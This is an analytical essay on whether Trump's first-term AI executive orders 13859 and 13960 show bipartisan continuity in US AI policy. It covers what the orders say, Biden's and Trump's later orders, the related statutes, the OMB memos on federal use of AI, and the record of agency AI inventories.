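# Trump's AI Executive Orders 13859 and 13960 and the Claim of Bipartisan Continuity

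## What the two orders say and what is claimed about them

Executive Orders (EOs) 13859 and 13960 are written directives to federal agencies on artificial intelligence (AI), which Donald Trump signed in his first term as president of the United States. EO 13859, signed on February 11, 2019, launched the American AI Initiative, a federal strategy for AI research, technical standards, workforce training and trade. EO 13960, signed on December 3, 2020, set principles for the government's own use of AI and ordered agencies to compile a yearly list of those uses. Joe Biden took office seven weeks later and revoked neither order. He issued his own AI order, EO 14110, in October 2023. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, and left his two earlier orders in place.

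Commentators have read this sequence as evidence that American AI policy is bipartisan at its core. They usually argue that Biden kept both AI orders although he reversed much else from Trump's first term, and that Trump kept them too, even as he revoked Biden's. The facts in this claim of bipartisan continuity are right, but the inference is less secure. Keeping an order is a sign of agreement only if the order still requires something and a president who disliked it would have had reason to revoke it.

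Most of the dates below come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that issues binding management rules to agencies.

| Date | Document | Content |
|---|---|---|
| February 11, 2019 | EO 13859 (Trump) | Launched the American AI Initiative |
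| November 17, 2020 | OMB memorandum M-21-06 | Guidance on regulating AI outside government, which EO 13859 required |
| December 3, 2020 | EO 13960 (Trump) | Principles and inventories for AI in federal agencies |
| December 2020 | AI in Government Act | Required OMB guidance on agencies' use of AI |
| January 1, 2021 | National AI Initiative Act | Gave a national AI research program a basis in statute |
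| December 2022 | Advancing American AI Act | Required agency AI inventories by statute |
| October 30, 2023 | EO 14110 (Biden) | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
| March 28, 2024 | OMB memorandum M-24-10 (the Biden memo) | Rules for agencies' use of AI |
| January 20, 2025 | EO 14148 (Trump) | Revoked EO 14110 |
| January 23, 2025 | EO 14179 (Trump) | Called for an AI action plan and a revision of the Biden memo |
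| April 3, 2025 | OMB memorandum M-25-21 (the Trump memo) | Replaced the Biden memo |
| April 3, 2026 | Deadline in the Trump memo | Agencies to document their safeguards for high-impact AI, meaning uses with significant effects on rights, safety or access to services |

### How long an executive order lasts

*Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a primer for Congress, notes that neither the Constitution nor any statute defines an executive order, though nobody now disputes the president's power to issue one. An order has the force of law if it is based on authority that the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president. It stays in effect after he leaves office, until a court strikes it down or a president or (in most cases) Congress changes or revokes it. A successor can revoke it with a new order, for any reason and without consulting anyone.

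Presidents use this freedom. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) traces a rule requiring federal contractors to tell employees that they need not join a union through four presidencies. George H. W. Bush imposed it in 1992, Bill Clinton dropped it in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001 and Barack Obama dropped it again in 2009. Ed Gillespie, a counselor to the younger Bush, described another order as one "that future presidents have to repeal or live with". Repealing an order requires action but leaving it in place does not, so an order can survive because both parties value it or because everyone has forgotten it.

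Anyone can check whether an order is still in force using tables kept by the National Archives and the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* refers readers to these tables. Secondary lists are less dependable. AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities* lists both of Trump's first-term orders under "Revoked or Superseded", though it notes that the status of EO 13960 needs checking. But GAO wrote in September 2025 that EO 13859 "remains in effect", and it counted duties from both orders as current.

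The public cannot enforce either order, even while it is in force. Section 10(c) of EO 13859 (Federal Register, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2019) and section 10(c) of EO 13960 (Federal Register, 2020) contain the same standard sentence providing that the order creates no right or benefit that any party can enforce against the United States, its agencies or its officials. A citizen therefore cannot sue under EO 13960 if an agency skips its AI inventory. Pressure to comply has to come from the White House, Congress or auditors. Both orders also apply only "subject to the availability of appropriations", so neither adds to the funding Congress has approved.

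### EO 13859: the American AI Initiative

Trump set out five principles in the first order. The United States must:

- drive breakthroughs in AI across government, industry and universities
- develop technical standards and lower the barriers to safe testing and deployment
- train workers to develop and apply AI
- foster public trust while protecting civil liberties, privacy and American values
- promote an international environment that opens markets to American AI companies, while keeping critical technology from strategic competitors

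The order then gives six objectives to "implementing agencies", meaning those that research or deploy AI, fund education, or regulate AI applications. These agencies are to promote sustained investment in research; widen access to federal data, models and computing; reduce barriers to the use of AI; ensure that technical standards limit vulnerability to attack and reflect federal priorities; train researchers and users; and carry out an action plan to protect the American lead in AI. Nothing in either list seems like something a Democratic president would have needed to remove.

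The directives are more specific. Agencies that perform or fund research must treat AI as a priority and budget an amount "appropriate for this prioritization". Each year they must send their plans to OMB and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and within 90 days of receiving their appropriations they must estimate what each program will spend on AI. Trump named no sum. *What’s in the New Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), published the day after the signing by the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, pointed out that the order did not mention raising total research spending, which had been a goal of the Obama administration.

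Every agency must review its data and models to find material that outside researchers could use. OMB had 90 days to ask the public which federal datasets needed better access or quality, and 120 days to update its guidance on data and source code inventories. The Departments of Defense, Commerce, Energy, and Health and Human Services, together with NASA and the National Science Foundation, must give AI priority when allocating high-performance computing. A White House committee on AI had 180 days to report on cloud computing for federally funded research.

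Section 6, on regulation, gave OMB 180 days to issue a memorandum that would guide agencies on whether and how to regulate AI applications and consider ways to lower barriers to their use. OMB had to publish a draft for comment first. Agencies with regulatory powers then had another 180 days to submit plans for achieving consistency with the memorandum. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), which checked both orders line by line, found that OMB issued the final version, M-21-06, in November 2020, more than a year late. M-21-06 does not cover the government's own use of AI, which is the subject of the Biden memo and the Trump memo. OMB also addressed it to independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, though the American Action Forum had expected them to fall outside it.

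The same section gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, 180 days to plan the government's part in developing technical standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems. The plan had to identify the standards agencies needed most and the standards bodies they should join. NIST published it on schedule in August 2019.

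The workforce directive requires agencies that award education grants to consider AI a priority in their existing fellowship and service programs, with preference for American citizens where the law permits. The remaining directive calls for an action plan within 120 days to protect the American lead from foreign adversaries, and allows the government to classify all or part of the plan.

### EO 13960: the government's own use of AI

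EO 13960 is narrower in subject and more exact in procedure. Section 3 contains nine principles, under which an agency's AI must be:

- lawful and respectful of the nation's values, including the law on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
- purposeful and performance-driven, with benefits that significantly outweigh the risks
- accurate, reliable and effective, in uses that match its training
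- safe, secure and resilient, including against deliberate manipulation
- understandable to experts, users and others, as appropriate
- responsible and traceable, with clear human roles and good records
- regularly monitored, with a means of switching off applications whose results depart from their intended use
- transparent to Congress and the public, to the extent practicable
- accountable, with safeguards, audits and staff training

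The wording of the obligation wavers. In section 2 agencies "be guided by" the principles, while in section 3 they "shall adhere" to them.

The order exempts the Defense Department, agencies that lie wholly within the intelligence community, and independent regulatory agencies. In other agencies, it does not apply to AI in defense or national security systems, AI inside common commercial products such as word processors and map navigation, or AI research and development. It does cover both new and existing systems, including those that contractors build for an agency's mission.

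The nine principles were general, and agency officials needed more specific guidance to apply them to particular systems. OMB had 180 days, until June 1, 2021, to post a roadmap of the policy guidance it planned to write or revise, with a timetable and, where appropriate, a schedule for consulting the public.

The AI use case inventory has its own sequence of steps:

1. Within 60 days, the Chief Information Officers Council, a body of agencies' senior technology officials, sets the criteria and format.
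2. Within 180 days of that, and every year afterwards, each agency lists its current and planned uses of AI, leaving out classified and sensitive ones.
3. As part of the same exercise, the agency reviews the AI it already operates for any inconsistency with the order.
4. Within 60 days of finishing the inventory, it shares the list with other agencies.
5. Within 120 days of finishing, it publishes the list, to the extent practicable and lawful.
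6. Within the same 120 days, it draws up a plan to bring each application into line with the order or to retire those that fall short, and a designated official at the agency approves the plan.
7. Within 180 days of approval, it must "strive to implement" the plan, "subject to existing resource levels".

The duty to fix or retire is the strictest demand in either order, since an agency that took it literally would have to switch off software it was using. But each agency applies this duty to itself: it finds the inconsistency, writes and approves the remedy, and is then required only to try to carry it out.

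The White House's summary of the order, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Government*, lists staffing as the order's fourth main element, after the principles, the policy guidance and the inventories. The General Services Administration had 90 days to open an AI track in a fellowship program that brings in outside experts. The Office of Personnel Management had 45 days to list the programs that rotate employees between agencies and work out how they could spread AI expertise.

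### One-off deadlines and continuing duties

The distinction between one-off deadlines and continuing duties is useful for assessing the claim of continuity. A one-off deadline requires an agency to deliver a single product, such as a report or a public notice, by a certain date. Once the agency has delivered it, or the date has passed and nobody pursues it, the next administration has nothing left to carry out. A continuing duty requires work from every administration until somebody ends it.

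Lawrence and colleagues counted 23 duties in EO 13859, 11 with a deadline, and 17 in EO 13960, 12 with a deadline. These figures make EO 13960 look more short-lived than it is, because the 12 include the inventory, which had a deadline for its first edition but must be repeated by agencies every year.

Most of the deadlines in EO 13859 had passed before Biden took office, so he had nothing to carry out under them and nothing to gain by revoking them. The main exception was the regulators' plans, due in May 2021. Trump signed EO 13960 48 days before he left office, so the roadmap and the first inventories fell to Biden's administration. Lawrence and colleagues found no such roadmap when they looked in November 2022, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published in December 2023, still recorded no government-wide guidance on how agencies should acquire and use AI. Biden had kept the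 order in force while OMB missed one of its central deadlines, which no court could enforce.

Agencies occasionally complete required work after missing the deadline. The Personnel Office's list of rotation programs was due in January 2021, and the office had completed it by July 2025. It was prompted by a December 2023 recommendation from GAO, the federal auditor, rather than by either president.

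GAO listed 94 AI requirements with government-wide reach that were current as of July 2025. Thirteen come from EO 13859 and three from EO 13960. The three cover the yearly inventory, the yearly review for inconsistencies, and the use of voluntary industry standards, but not the plan to fix or retire AI. Many of the thirteen require agencies to consider, explore or identify something, which an administration of almost any outlook could say it was doing. One of the thirteen is a duty to advise the National Council for the American Worker, which no longer exists. GAO kept it on the list because the order is still in effect.

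A few duties have a visible yearly product, and these are better evidence of continuity than the survival of the orders themselves. Lawrence and colleagues judged that agencies were carrying out the research-budget duties of EO 13859 through annual spending reports, which continued into Biden's first budget. The inventory is the other clear case, but only until December 2022, when Congress wrote it into the Advancing American AI Act. After that, agencies would have had to compile it even if a president had revoked EO 13960.

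## What the legal record shows

As of December 5, 2026, both of Trump's first-term AI orders appear to be in force. Neither Biden nor Trump seems to have amended, superseded or revoked either one in any order up to EO 14439, which Trump signed on November 20, 2026.

The evidence is strongest for the years before 2026. The notes to the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, reprint many executive orders, and the editors mark those a president has withdrawn. In January 2026, the notes still included the full text of EO 13960, with no amendment marked. GAO had confirmed in September 2025 that EO 13859 was in effect. EO 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), mentions neither EO 13859 nor EO 13960. That July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026)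 described EO 14409 as the latest in a series of orders on AI and cybersecurity.

For the months since then, the evidence is mostly a list of order titles, none of which suggests a change. Titles are an imperfect guide because presidents sometimes revoke an earlier order in the middle of one on another subject. The only later order evidently about AI is EO 14434 of September 29, 2026, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which anyone who needs certainty would need to read.

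### Biden's use of EO 13960

Biden had many occasions to revoke the two AI orders. He began withdrawing Trump's directives on his first day, and he was still doing so after he signed EO 14110 in October 2023. Among Trump's technology orders, he revoked those against TikTok, WeChat and other Chinese-made software, along with one on online censorship, but kept a 2019 order on the supply chain for communications equipment. This record makes it a little less likely that his staff overlooked the AI orders, although most of the technology orders he revoked had led to lawsuits and the AI orders had not.

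Biden's own AI order is better evidence than his silence. In section 10.1 of EO 14110, which deals with the government's use of AI, he relied on EO 13960 twice:

- He gave OMB 150 days to write guidance under which agencies would appoint chief AI officers. Those officers would take on the duties in section 8(c) of EO 13960, where Trump had asked each agency to name an official to coordinate its work on the nine principles.
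- He told OMB to issue yearly instructions for the AI use case inventory, and to update or replace the guidance that section 5 of EO 13960 had called for.

Both provisions presuppose that EO 13960 is in force. Biden's drafters had read the order and chosen to work from it, which shows more agreement than merely leaving it in place would. But the agreement was about administrative procedures. Biden paired the section 8(c) duties with duties from one of his own orders on racial equity, a purpose Trump did not have in mind. For the inventory, he cited the 2022 statute, not Trump's order, as OMB's authority. OMB issued the guidance on March 28, 2024, 150 days after Biden asked for it, although it had never met Trump's deadline for a roadmap. Neither provision relies on EO 13859.

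### Trump's revocation of EO 14110

Trump revoked EO 14110 within hours of taking office, through EO 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The U.S. Code notes place the revocation at section 2(ggg), the 59th entry by its lettering. Trump gave one justification for the whole list, that Biden's administration had embedded "unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" in the government. The list covered only Biden's actions, so Trump's own AI orders could not have been on it.

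Three days later Trump signed EO 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. As printed in the Federal Register (2025), its opening section describes it as an order that "revokes certain existing AI policies", but none of its clauses revokes anything, and section 5 refers to EO 14110 as already revoked. In December 2025, Trump wrote in EO 14365, an order against state AI laws, that he had acted against his predecessor's policy "pursuant to" EO 14179. But it was EO 14148 that revoked EO 14110, while EO 14179 dealt with actions taken under Biden's order.

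The order required three White House advisers, for science, AI and national security, to immediately review all policies, directives, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under EO 14110. The advisers had to identify any that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, as the law allowed. If this could not be done immediately, they had to grant any exemptions available under the existing rules. OMB had 60 days to revise the Biden memo and a companion memorandum, M-24-18.

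The review covered only actions taken under EO 14110. Trump did not ask anyone to examine EO 13859 or EO 13960 against the new policy, so the fact that they remained in force in January 2025 does not reflect a new judgment that they were worth keeping.

Six months later, Trump did deliberately tie a new order to EO 13960. EO 14319 of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), opens by stating that it is "building on" the earlier order. It allows agencies to buy only large language models (the systems behind chatbots) that developers have built to two "Unbiased AI Principles". A model must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and it must not favor "ideological dogmas"; the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. OMB had 120 days to write guidance. Agencies must then include the principles in new contracts, along with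 a term that makes the vendor pay to decommission a model if the agency ends the contract over a breach the vendor failed to fix.

EO 14319 (2025) borrows selectively from EO 13960 (2020). The older order already covered agencies' purchases of AI and required accuracy. Both orders make it the policy of the United States "to promote the innovation and use of" AI, but the 2025 sentence ends at "trustworthy AI" and omits the 2020 version's references to public trust, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. None of the nine principles in EO 13960 mentions ideology. EO 14319 also applies to the military departments, which EO 13960 exempts, though OMB may make exceptions for national security systems.

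Biden and Trump have both built on EO 13960, Biden to support racial equity and Trump to oppose diversity programs. The order's general language made both uses possible. Its repeated use is stronger evidence that each president found the text convenient than that they agreed on what trustworthy AI means.

EO 13859 has no comparable record. Trump did not mention it in EO 14179, EO 14319 or EO 14409, or in four other AI orders from 2025, which concern data center permits, exports, scientific research and state laws. Several of these orders give new directions for work he had already ordered in 2019. EO 14320 promotes sales of American AI abroad, and EO 14363, which launched a research program called the Genesis Mission, opens federal datasets and computing to AI researchers.

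### What Congress put into statute

Congress has given parts of EO 13960 a statutory basis, which no president can remove alone. It did so mainly through the Advancing American AI Act, which became law on December 23, 2022.

Section 7224 of the Act requires OMB to consider the principles of EO 13960 when it prepares the guidance on agencies' use of AI required by an earlier statute, the AI in Government Act. OMB must also consider the recommendations of the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body Congress created in 2018, and the views of civil liberties experts, academics and industry, among others. The obligation is light, since OMB can consider the nine principles and then depart from them. But OMB would still have to consider them if a president revoked EO 13960.

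Section 7225 is firmer because it directs OMB to require each agency to keep an inventory of its current and planned uses of AI, share it with other agencies and publish it, as far as is practicable and lawful. The Defense Department is exempt, as it is under Trump's order. The Act's definition of an agency includes independent regulatory agencies, which Trump's order left out.

The inventory requirement is temporary, however. OMB had 60 days from enactment to impose it and must maintain it "for a period of 5 years", so it lapses between December 2027 and February 2028, depending on when the five years began. Unless Congress extends the requirement, the inventory will then depend again on EO 13960 and whatever OMB chooses to require, and revoking the order would have more effect than it would now.

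The table compares the main continuing parts of EO 13960 with the two statutes.

| Part of EO 13960 | Statutory counterpart | Effect of revoking the order |
|---|---|---|
| Nine principles | OMB must consider them when writing guidance | Agencies would no longer have to follow them directly |
| AI use case inventory | Advancing American AI Act, section 7225 | The inventory would continue until the section lapses |
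| OMB policy guidance | AI in Government Act, section 104, with updates every two years for ten years | The guidance would continue |
| Review of existing AI and plans to fix or retire it | Only a plan to comply with OMB's guidance | The duty to review each application against the order would end |

Section 104 also helps explain why Trump told OMB in EO 14179 to revise the Biden memo. Scrapping it without a replacement would have left OMB in breach of a statute Trump had signed in December 2020.

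The 2022 Act is stronger evidence of bipartisan continuity than any president's inaction, because lawmakers had to act to write Trump's order into law by name. Democrats controlled both houses of Congress when it passed, and Biden signed it. The evidence is still limited, because the Act was a small part of the annual defense bill, and few members can have based their vote on AI inventories. The Act also makes Biden's later silence weaker evidence of continuity, since revoking EO 13960 would no longer have ended the inventory.

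Congress did less for EO 13859. The National AI Initiative Act, which became law on January 1, 2021, covers much of the same ground. It established a national AI research program with an advisory committee and gave NIST and the National Science Foundation AI responsibilities. But that program is separate from the order, and the Act has no evident counterpart to the order's instructions on reviewing federal data and regulating private AI. Revoking EO 13859 would have left the research program in place and ended those instructions, most of which agencies had already carried out or let lapse. Trump also can't take credit for the Act's final passage, because it was part of a defense bill that Congress enacted over his veto, which he issued for reasons unrelated to AI.

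The Act produced one clear case of continuity. Biden's EO 14110 and Trump's EO 14179 both cite the definition of AI that Congress wrote in the Act (15 U.S.C. § 9401), which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. Trump's earlier EO 13960 had used an older definition from a 2018 defense act.

### How much survival proves

The 2022 Act and Biden's citations of the orders are positive evidence of continuity. The more common argument starts from the fact that Biden did not revoke the orders, and its strength depends on how often he left Trump's orders in place.

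Biden left most of Trump's first-term executive orders in place. Trump signed 220, of which 72 had been revoked by January 2025 and 148, or 67 percent, had not. The share was almost the same for orders he signed late in the term. Of the 25 from EO 13960 onward, Biden revoked 8 and left 17.

A simple calculation shows what follows. Suppose that an observer starts with even odds on whether Biden endorsed an order or merely ignored it. Suppose also that an endorsed order is almost certain to survive, while an ignored one survives 67 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the observer should multiply the starting odds by the ratio of those two chances:

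1 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 1.5

The probability of endorsement rises modestly, from 50 percent to about 60 percent. The second order's survival adds less evidence than the first's, because an administration that ignored one AI order would probably have ignored the other too.

These numbers are illustrative. The 67 percent only roughly approximates the chance that an ignored order survives, because it averages over all orders, including those Biden actively opposed. An order he was indifferent to would have survived more often. If that chance were 90 percent, the odds of endorsement would rise only to about 10 to 9.

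Other features of the count, however, inflate the survival rate. Trump's 220 orders include five that adjusted federal pay and four that closed government offices for a day, which nobody would have reason to revoke. Without those nine, the rate falls slightly, to 66 percent. Many more orders had already served their purpose, such as the 2018 order that created a task force on the Postal Service. If every such order could be removed, the rate would be lower, and survival would mean more. But this applies more to EO 13960 than to EO 13859, whose deadlines had mostly passed by then.

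Revocation is also an unreliable sign of rejection. Biden revoked Trump's orders on a council of science advisers and a committee on quantum computing, then set up his own versions of both. Trump himself made five of the 72 revocations during his first term, to replace or tidy up earlier orders. A count of revoked orders therefore overstates how much of Trump's policy Biden rejected.

Survival is more useful for ruling out strong opposition. If Biden had strongly opposed an order, he would probably have revoked it within four years. If only one opposed order in five survives, an observer who began with even odds between endorsement and opposition should move to 5 to 1 for endorsement. The record is good evidence that Biden had no serious objection to either AI order, which is a smaller claim than saying he shared the policy behind them.

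### What each president did with the other's orders

Trump's decision to keep EO 13859 and EO 13960 in 2025 is almost no evidence of agreement between the parties, because he had issued both orders himself. His treatment of Biden's orders is more informative.

Trump revoked Biden's EO 14110 on his first day back in office. Biden had also signed EO 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, to speed construction of data centers and other AI infrastructure. Trump left that order off the list of revoked orders in EO 14148 and did not mention it in EO 14179. For six months, an observer could have cited it as a Biden AI policy that Trump had chosen to keep. He revoked it on July 23, 2025, in section 4 of EO 14318, which covers data center permits.

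Other Biden orders also stayed in force at first under Trump. He rescinded a second group of them in March 2025, amended one of Biden's last cybersecurity orders in June and revoked Biden's order on economic competition in August. An order that survives a change of president may still be revoked later. The comparison with EO 13859 and EO 13960 is imperfect, because Biden kept both for his full four-year term, while Trump kept neither of Biden's AI orders.

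The case of EO 14141 also offers some support for continuity. In EO 14318, Trump dropped Biden's conditions and shortened environmental reviews, but he kept the goal of building AI data centers quickly and, like Biden, offered federal land for them.

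## What agencies were told to do and what they did

In 2025, Trump's OMB similarly replaced Biden's memo on the government's own use of AI but kept much of its content. The Biden memo is *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and the Trump memo is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

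*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst 2025), an article in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, is the closest comparison of the two memos. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist, contributed to the Biden memo while working in his White House, and Andrew Selbst is a law professor. By their count, OMB cut the text from about 14,700 words to about 9,700, but they found the continuity more striking than the changes.

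### What the Trump memo kept

Both memos use EO 13960's definition of AI, and OMB attached the same four notes to it in each. Under one note, no system is too simple to count as AI, so the rules can cover an ordinary statistical model as well as a chatbot.

Most of the administrative structure also survived. Every agency must have a chief AI officer and publish a compliance plan every two years until 2036. Every agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must also compile an annual inventory of its AI use cases. The about two dozen large agencies that must by law have a chief financial officer also need an AI governance board, chaired by the agency's deputy head.

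The strictest rule in the Biden memo also stayed in place. If AI significantly affects people's rights or safety, the agency must apply a set of minimum practices or stop using the AI. As before, a chief AI officer can waive a practice if it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

Some sentences in the Trump memo differ from those in the Biden memo only in the orders they cite. The Biden memo encourages agencies to develop their own practices, consistent with the principles in EO 13960 and two of Biden's orders. The matching sentence in the Trump memo keeps EO 13960 but replaces Biden's two orders with EO 14179.

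### What the Trump memo changed

| Subject | Biden memo | Trump memo |
|---|---|---|
| AI that needs safeguards | Two categories: rights-impacting and safety-impacting | One category: high-impact |
| Minimum practices | Nine for both categories, plus six for rights-impacting AI | Seven |
| Discrimination | Test for disparities between demographic groups and reduce harmful ones | Document potential effects on civil rights and any planned remedies |
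| Notice to people affected | Required, with exceptions | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Choice of a human instead of AI | Required for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Pilot programs | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |
| Deadline for the minimum practices | December 1, 2024, with extensions of up to a year | April 3, 2026 |

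OMB reduced the number of practices from fifteen to seven partly by merging several of them, so the drop in number overstates the cut. For example, it made independent evaluation part of the impact assessment. Public feedback and human review of contested decisions now apply to all high-impact AI, whereas the Biden memo required them only for rights-impacting AI.

The cuts to notice and opt-outs were larger. Under the Biden memo, an agency that used AI to deny someone a benefit had to tell that person and, where applicable, explain how to appeal. The Trump memo keeps the right to appeal but removes the notice requirement, so people may not know that AI was involved in a decision they could appeal.

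OMB also removed the words "equity" and "bias". Biden's version told agencies to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination, caused harmful bias or decreased equity. The Trump memo refers only to discrimination that is already unlawful. Friedler and Selbst note that Trump has narrowed what his administration counts as unlawful. In EO 14281 he rejected disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral-looking practice can discriminate through its results. Friedler and Selbst consider this theory especially important for AI, which can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it.

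The Trump memo also made a less visible change to how agencies decide whether an AI use needs safeguards. In both memos, the general test is whether the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects, and both list purposes that OMB presumes will meet it. The Biden memo applied that presumption if AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. The Trump memo applies it only if AI is a principal basis for the decision, so agencies can more easily leave out a tool that merely informs an official.

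The presumption also became easier to rebut. Biden's OMB let only the chief AI officer do this, after completing a documented risk assessment, and required a report to OMB within 30 days. Under the Trump memo, another official can make the decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB receives the decision on request. The memo dropped election infrastructure, most uses in education, emotion detection and child custody decisions from the list of presumed uses. Agencies must still apply the minimum practices to any of these uses that meet the general test.

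Other cuts are harder to interpret. Biden's OMB wanted agencies to show that AI suited a task better than the alternatives, while Trump's OMB asks them to compare its benefits with those of existing processes. Friedler and Selbst suggest that the Biden memo may have needed more explanation because agencies were new to the subject, but they also think Trump's OMB may have wanted to relax the standard. In the White House (2025) announcement of the new policies, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

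### Where the shared rules came from

If the shared rules began with EO 13960, Biden continued a Trump policy and Trump then resumed it. But if they began under Biden, Trump adopted part of a Democratic policy, and the fact that EO 13960 stayed in force does little to explain why the two administrations share those rules.

*New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, from the Washington research institute Brookings, credits two of Trump's first-term orders with setting early expectations for trustworthy AI, including risk-based principles and the agency inventories.

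Friedler and Selbst also credit EO 13960 with the inventory and the nine principles, but they trace most of the safeguards to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a white paper that Biden's Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022. The Blueprint contained five principles, on safety, discrimination, privacy, notice and human alternatives, with practical steps for each.

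Those who trace the Biden memo's protections to the Blueprint have two main pieces of evidence. In EO 14110, Biden told OMB to require practices drawn from the Blueprint and from NIST's risk management framework. The memo's wording also closely matches the Blueprint's. Both call for tests of AI in its "real-world context" that follow "domain-specific best practices, when available", and for a "fallback and escalation system" for people who contest a result. The NIST framework is a less likely source for the choice of what to protect, because it lets each organization decide how much risk to accept.

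Friedler co-wrote the Blueprint and so has a stake in its reputation, but anyone can check the matching passages. Part of the structure can be credited to EO 13960. Its requirement that agencies fix or retire AI inconsistent with the order was a precedent for the rule that they must stop using AI that lacks the minimum practices, and its principles already called for accuracy and regular monitoring. But it did not require impact assessments or human review for people who contest a decision, so Friedler and Selbst have the better case on the safeguards.

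Their account makes the Trump memo stronger evidence of agreement between the parties than the survival of EO 13960, because Trump's OMB was instructed to revise Biden's safeguards and kept many of them. It also removed most of the Blueprint's provisions on equity, notice and opting out.

Agreement on policy is only one possible reason that OMB kept parts of the Biden memo. Trump had given it just 60 days to revise the memo, and Friedler and Selbst point out that the original had taken a great deal of work, including a public comment period required by statute. Some of the staff were also the same. Lynne Parker, a senior White House science official in 2025, had worked on AI policy under Biden and in Trump's first term. Friedler and Selbst also argue that, whichever party is in power, any government with thousands of AI uses needs a document that turns general principles into instructions.

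### How far agencies carried out the first-term orders

Agencies were slow to carry out EO 13859 and EO 13960 under both presidents. Lawrence and colleagues, whose Stanford study first appeared in December 2022, checked 45 requirements: the 40 in the two orders and five in the AI in Government Act. They found public evidence of implementation for fewer than 40 percent of them.

The same researchers searched for AI use case inventories at up to 220 agencies. Nearly half had published none, including some that were demonstrably using machine learning. This method misses unpublished work, but that matters less here because agencies were supposed to publish their inventories.

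GAO's December 2023 review of 23 large agencies also examined the quality of their AI inventories. Twenty of the agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Only five of the 20 provided comprehensive information, and the other 15 submitted data with gaps or errors. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, three years after Trump signed Executive Order 13960 and almost three years into Biden's term.

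Compliance was worse with M-21-06, the memorandum on regulating private AI. Of the regulators Lawrence and colleagues examined, 88 percent had not published the required plan, which was due in May 2021. Most of this noncompliance occurred under Biden, who neither revoked the requirement nor got agencies to meet it.

M-21-06 is still cited despite those missing plans. A footnote in the Trump memo refers agencies to it for guidance on AI outside the government. The earlier Biden memo excludes that subject from its scope but does not mention M-21-06. The difference suggests that this part of the 2019 program mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats.

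### What the inventories show

The AI use case inventory is the clearest example of a first-term requirement that grew under both presidents. The Environmental Protection Agency's public page, *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, cites both EO 13960 and the Advancing American AI Act as the reasons for its 2025 list. OMB published the latest government-wide total, which covers 2025, in April 2026.

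| Inventory year | Reported uses | Changes in reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 700 | No information about risks |
| 2024 | 2,133 | Agencies identified rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI |
| 2025 | 3,611 | Agencies identified high-impact AI; NASA added research uses |

The 2023 figure is an estimate from Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which put the 2025 total at five times the 2023 total. The 2024 total comes from PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives the 2025 total but uses a lower 2024 figure of 1,757. It therefore reports growth of 105 percent in 2025, while Brookings reports 69 percent.

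Changes in reporting account for some of the growth. NASA reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but its spokeswoman told the trade publication FedScoop that its actual use of AI had not changed much. NASA had begun to include research and development projects it previously left out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the government-wide total would have grown from 2,115 to 3,186, or about 51 percent.

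The number of agencies reporting AI uses also rose, from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025. But uses increased even within a fixed group of 11 agencies, where GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counted 571 in 2023 and 1,110 a year later.

The totals include planned projects and some retired ones. Brookings notes that the totals omit AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting initiative. The inventories are therefore good evidence that a reporting duty survived, but a less reliable measure of how much AI the government uses.

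### Compliance with the minimum practices

Agencies' first reports under the Biden memo were uneven. Friedler and Selbst contrast two departments with similar numbers of uses in the 2024 inventory. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed 229 uses, of which 145 affected rights or safety, and had extensions for almost all of those 145. It published detailed assessments of the systems without extensions. For example, it disclosed that a model for predicting suicide risk among veterans was becoming less accurate and was being updated.

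The Justice Department listed 240 AI uses, of which 140 affected rights or safety, and took no extensions. It entered "None" under key risks for every system in operation that it had to assess, including gunshot detection and biometric identification, whose risks are well documented. An agency could meet the reporting requirement without showing that it had considered the risks.

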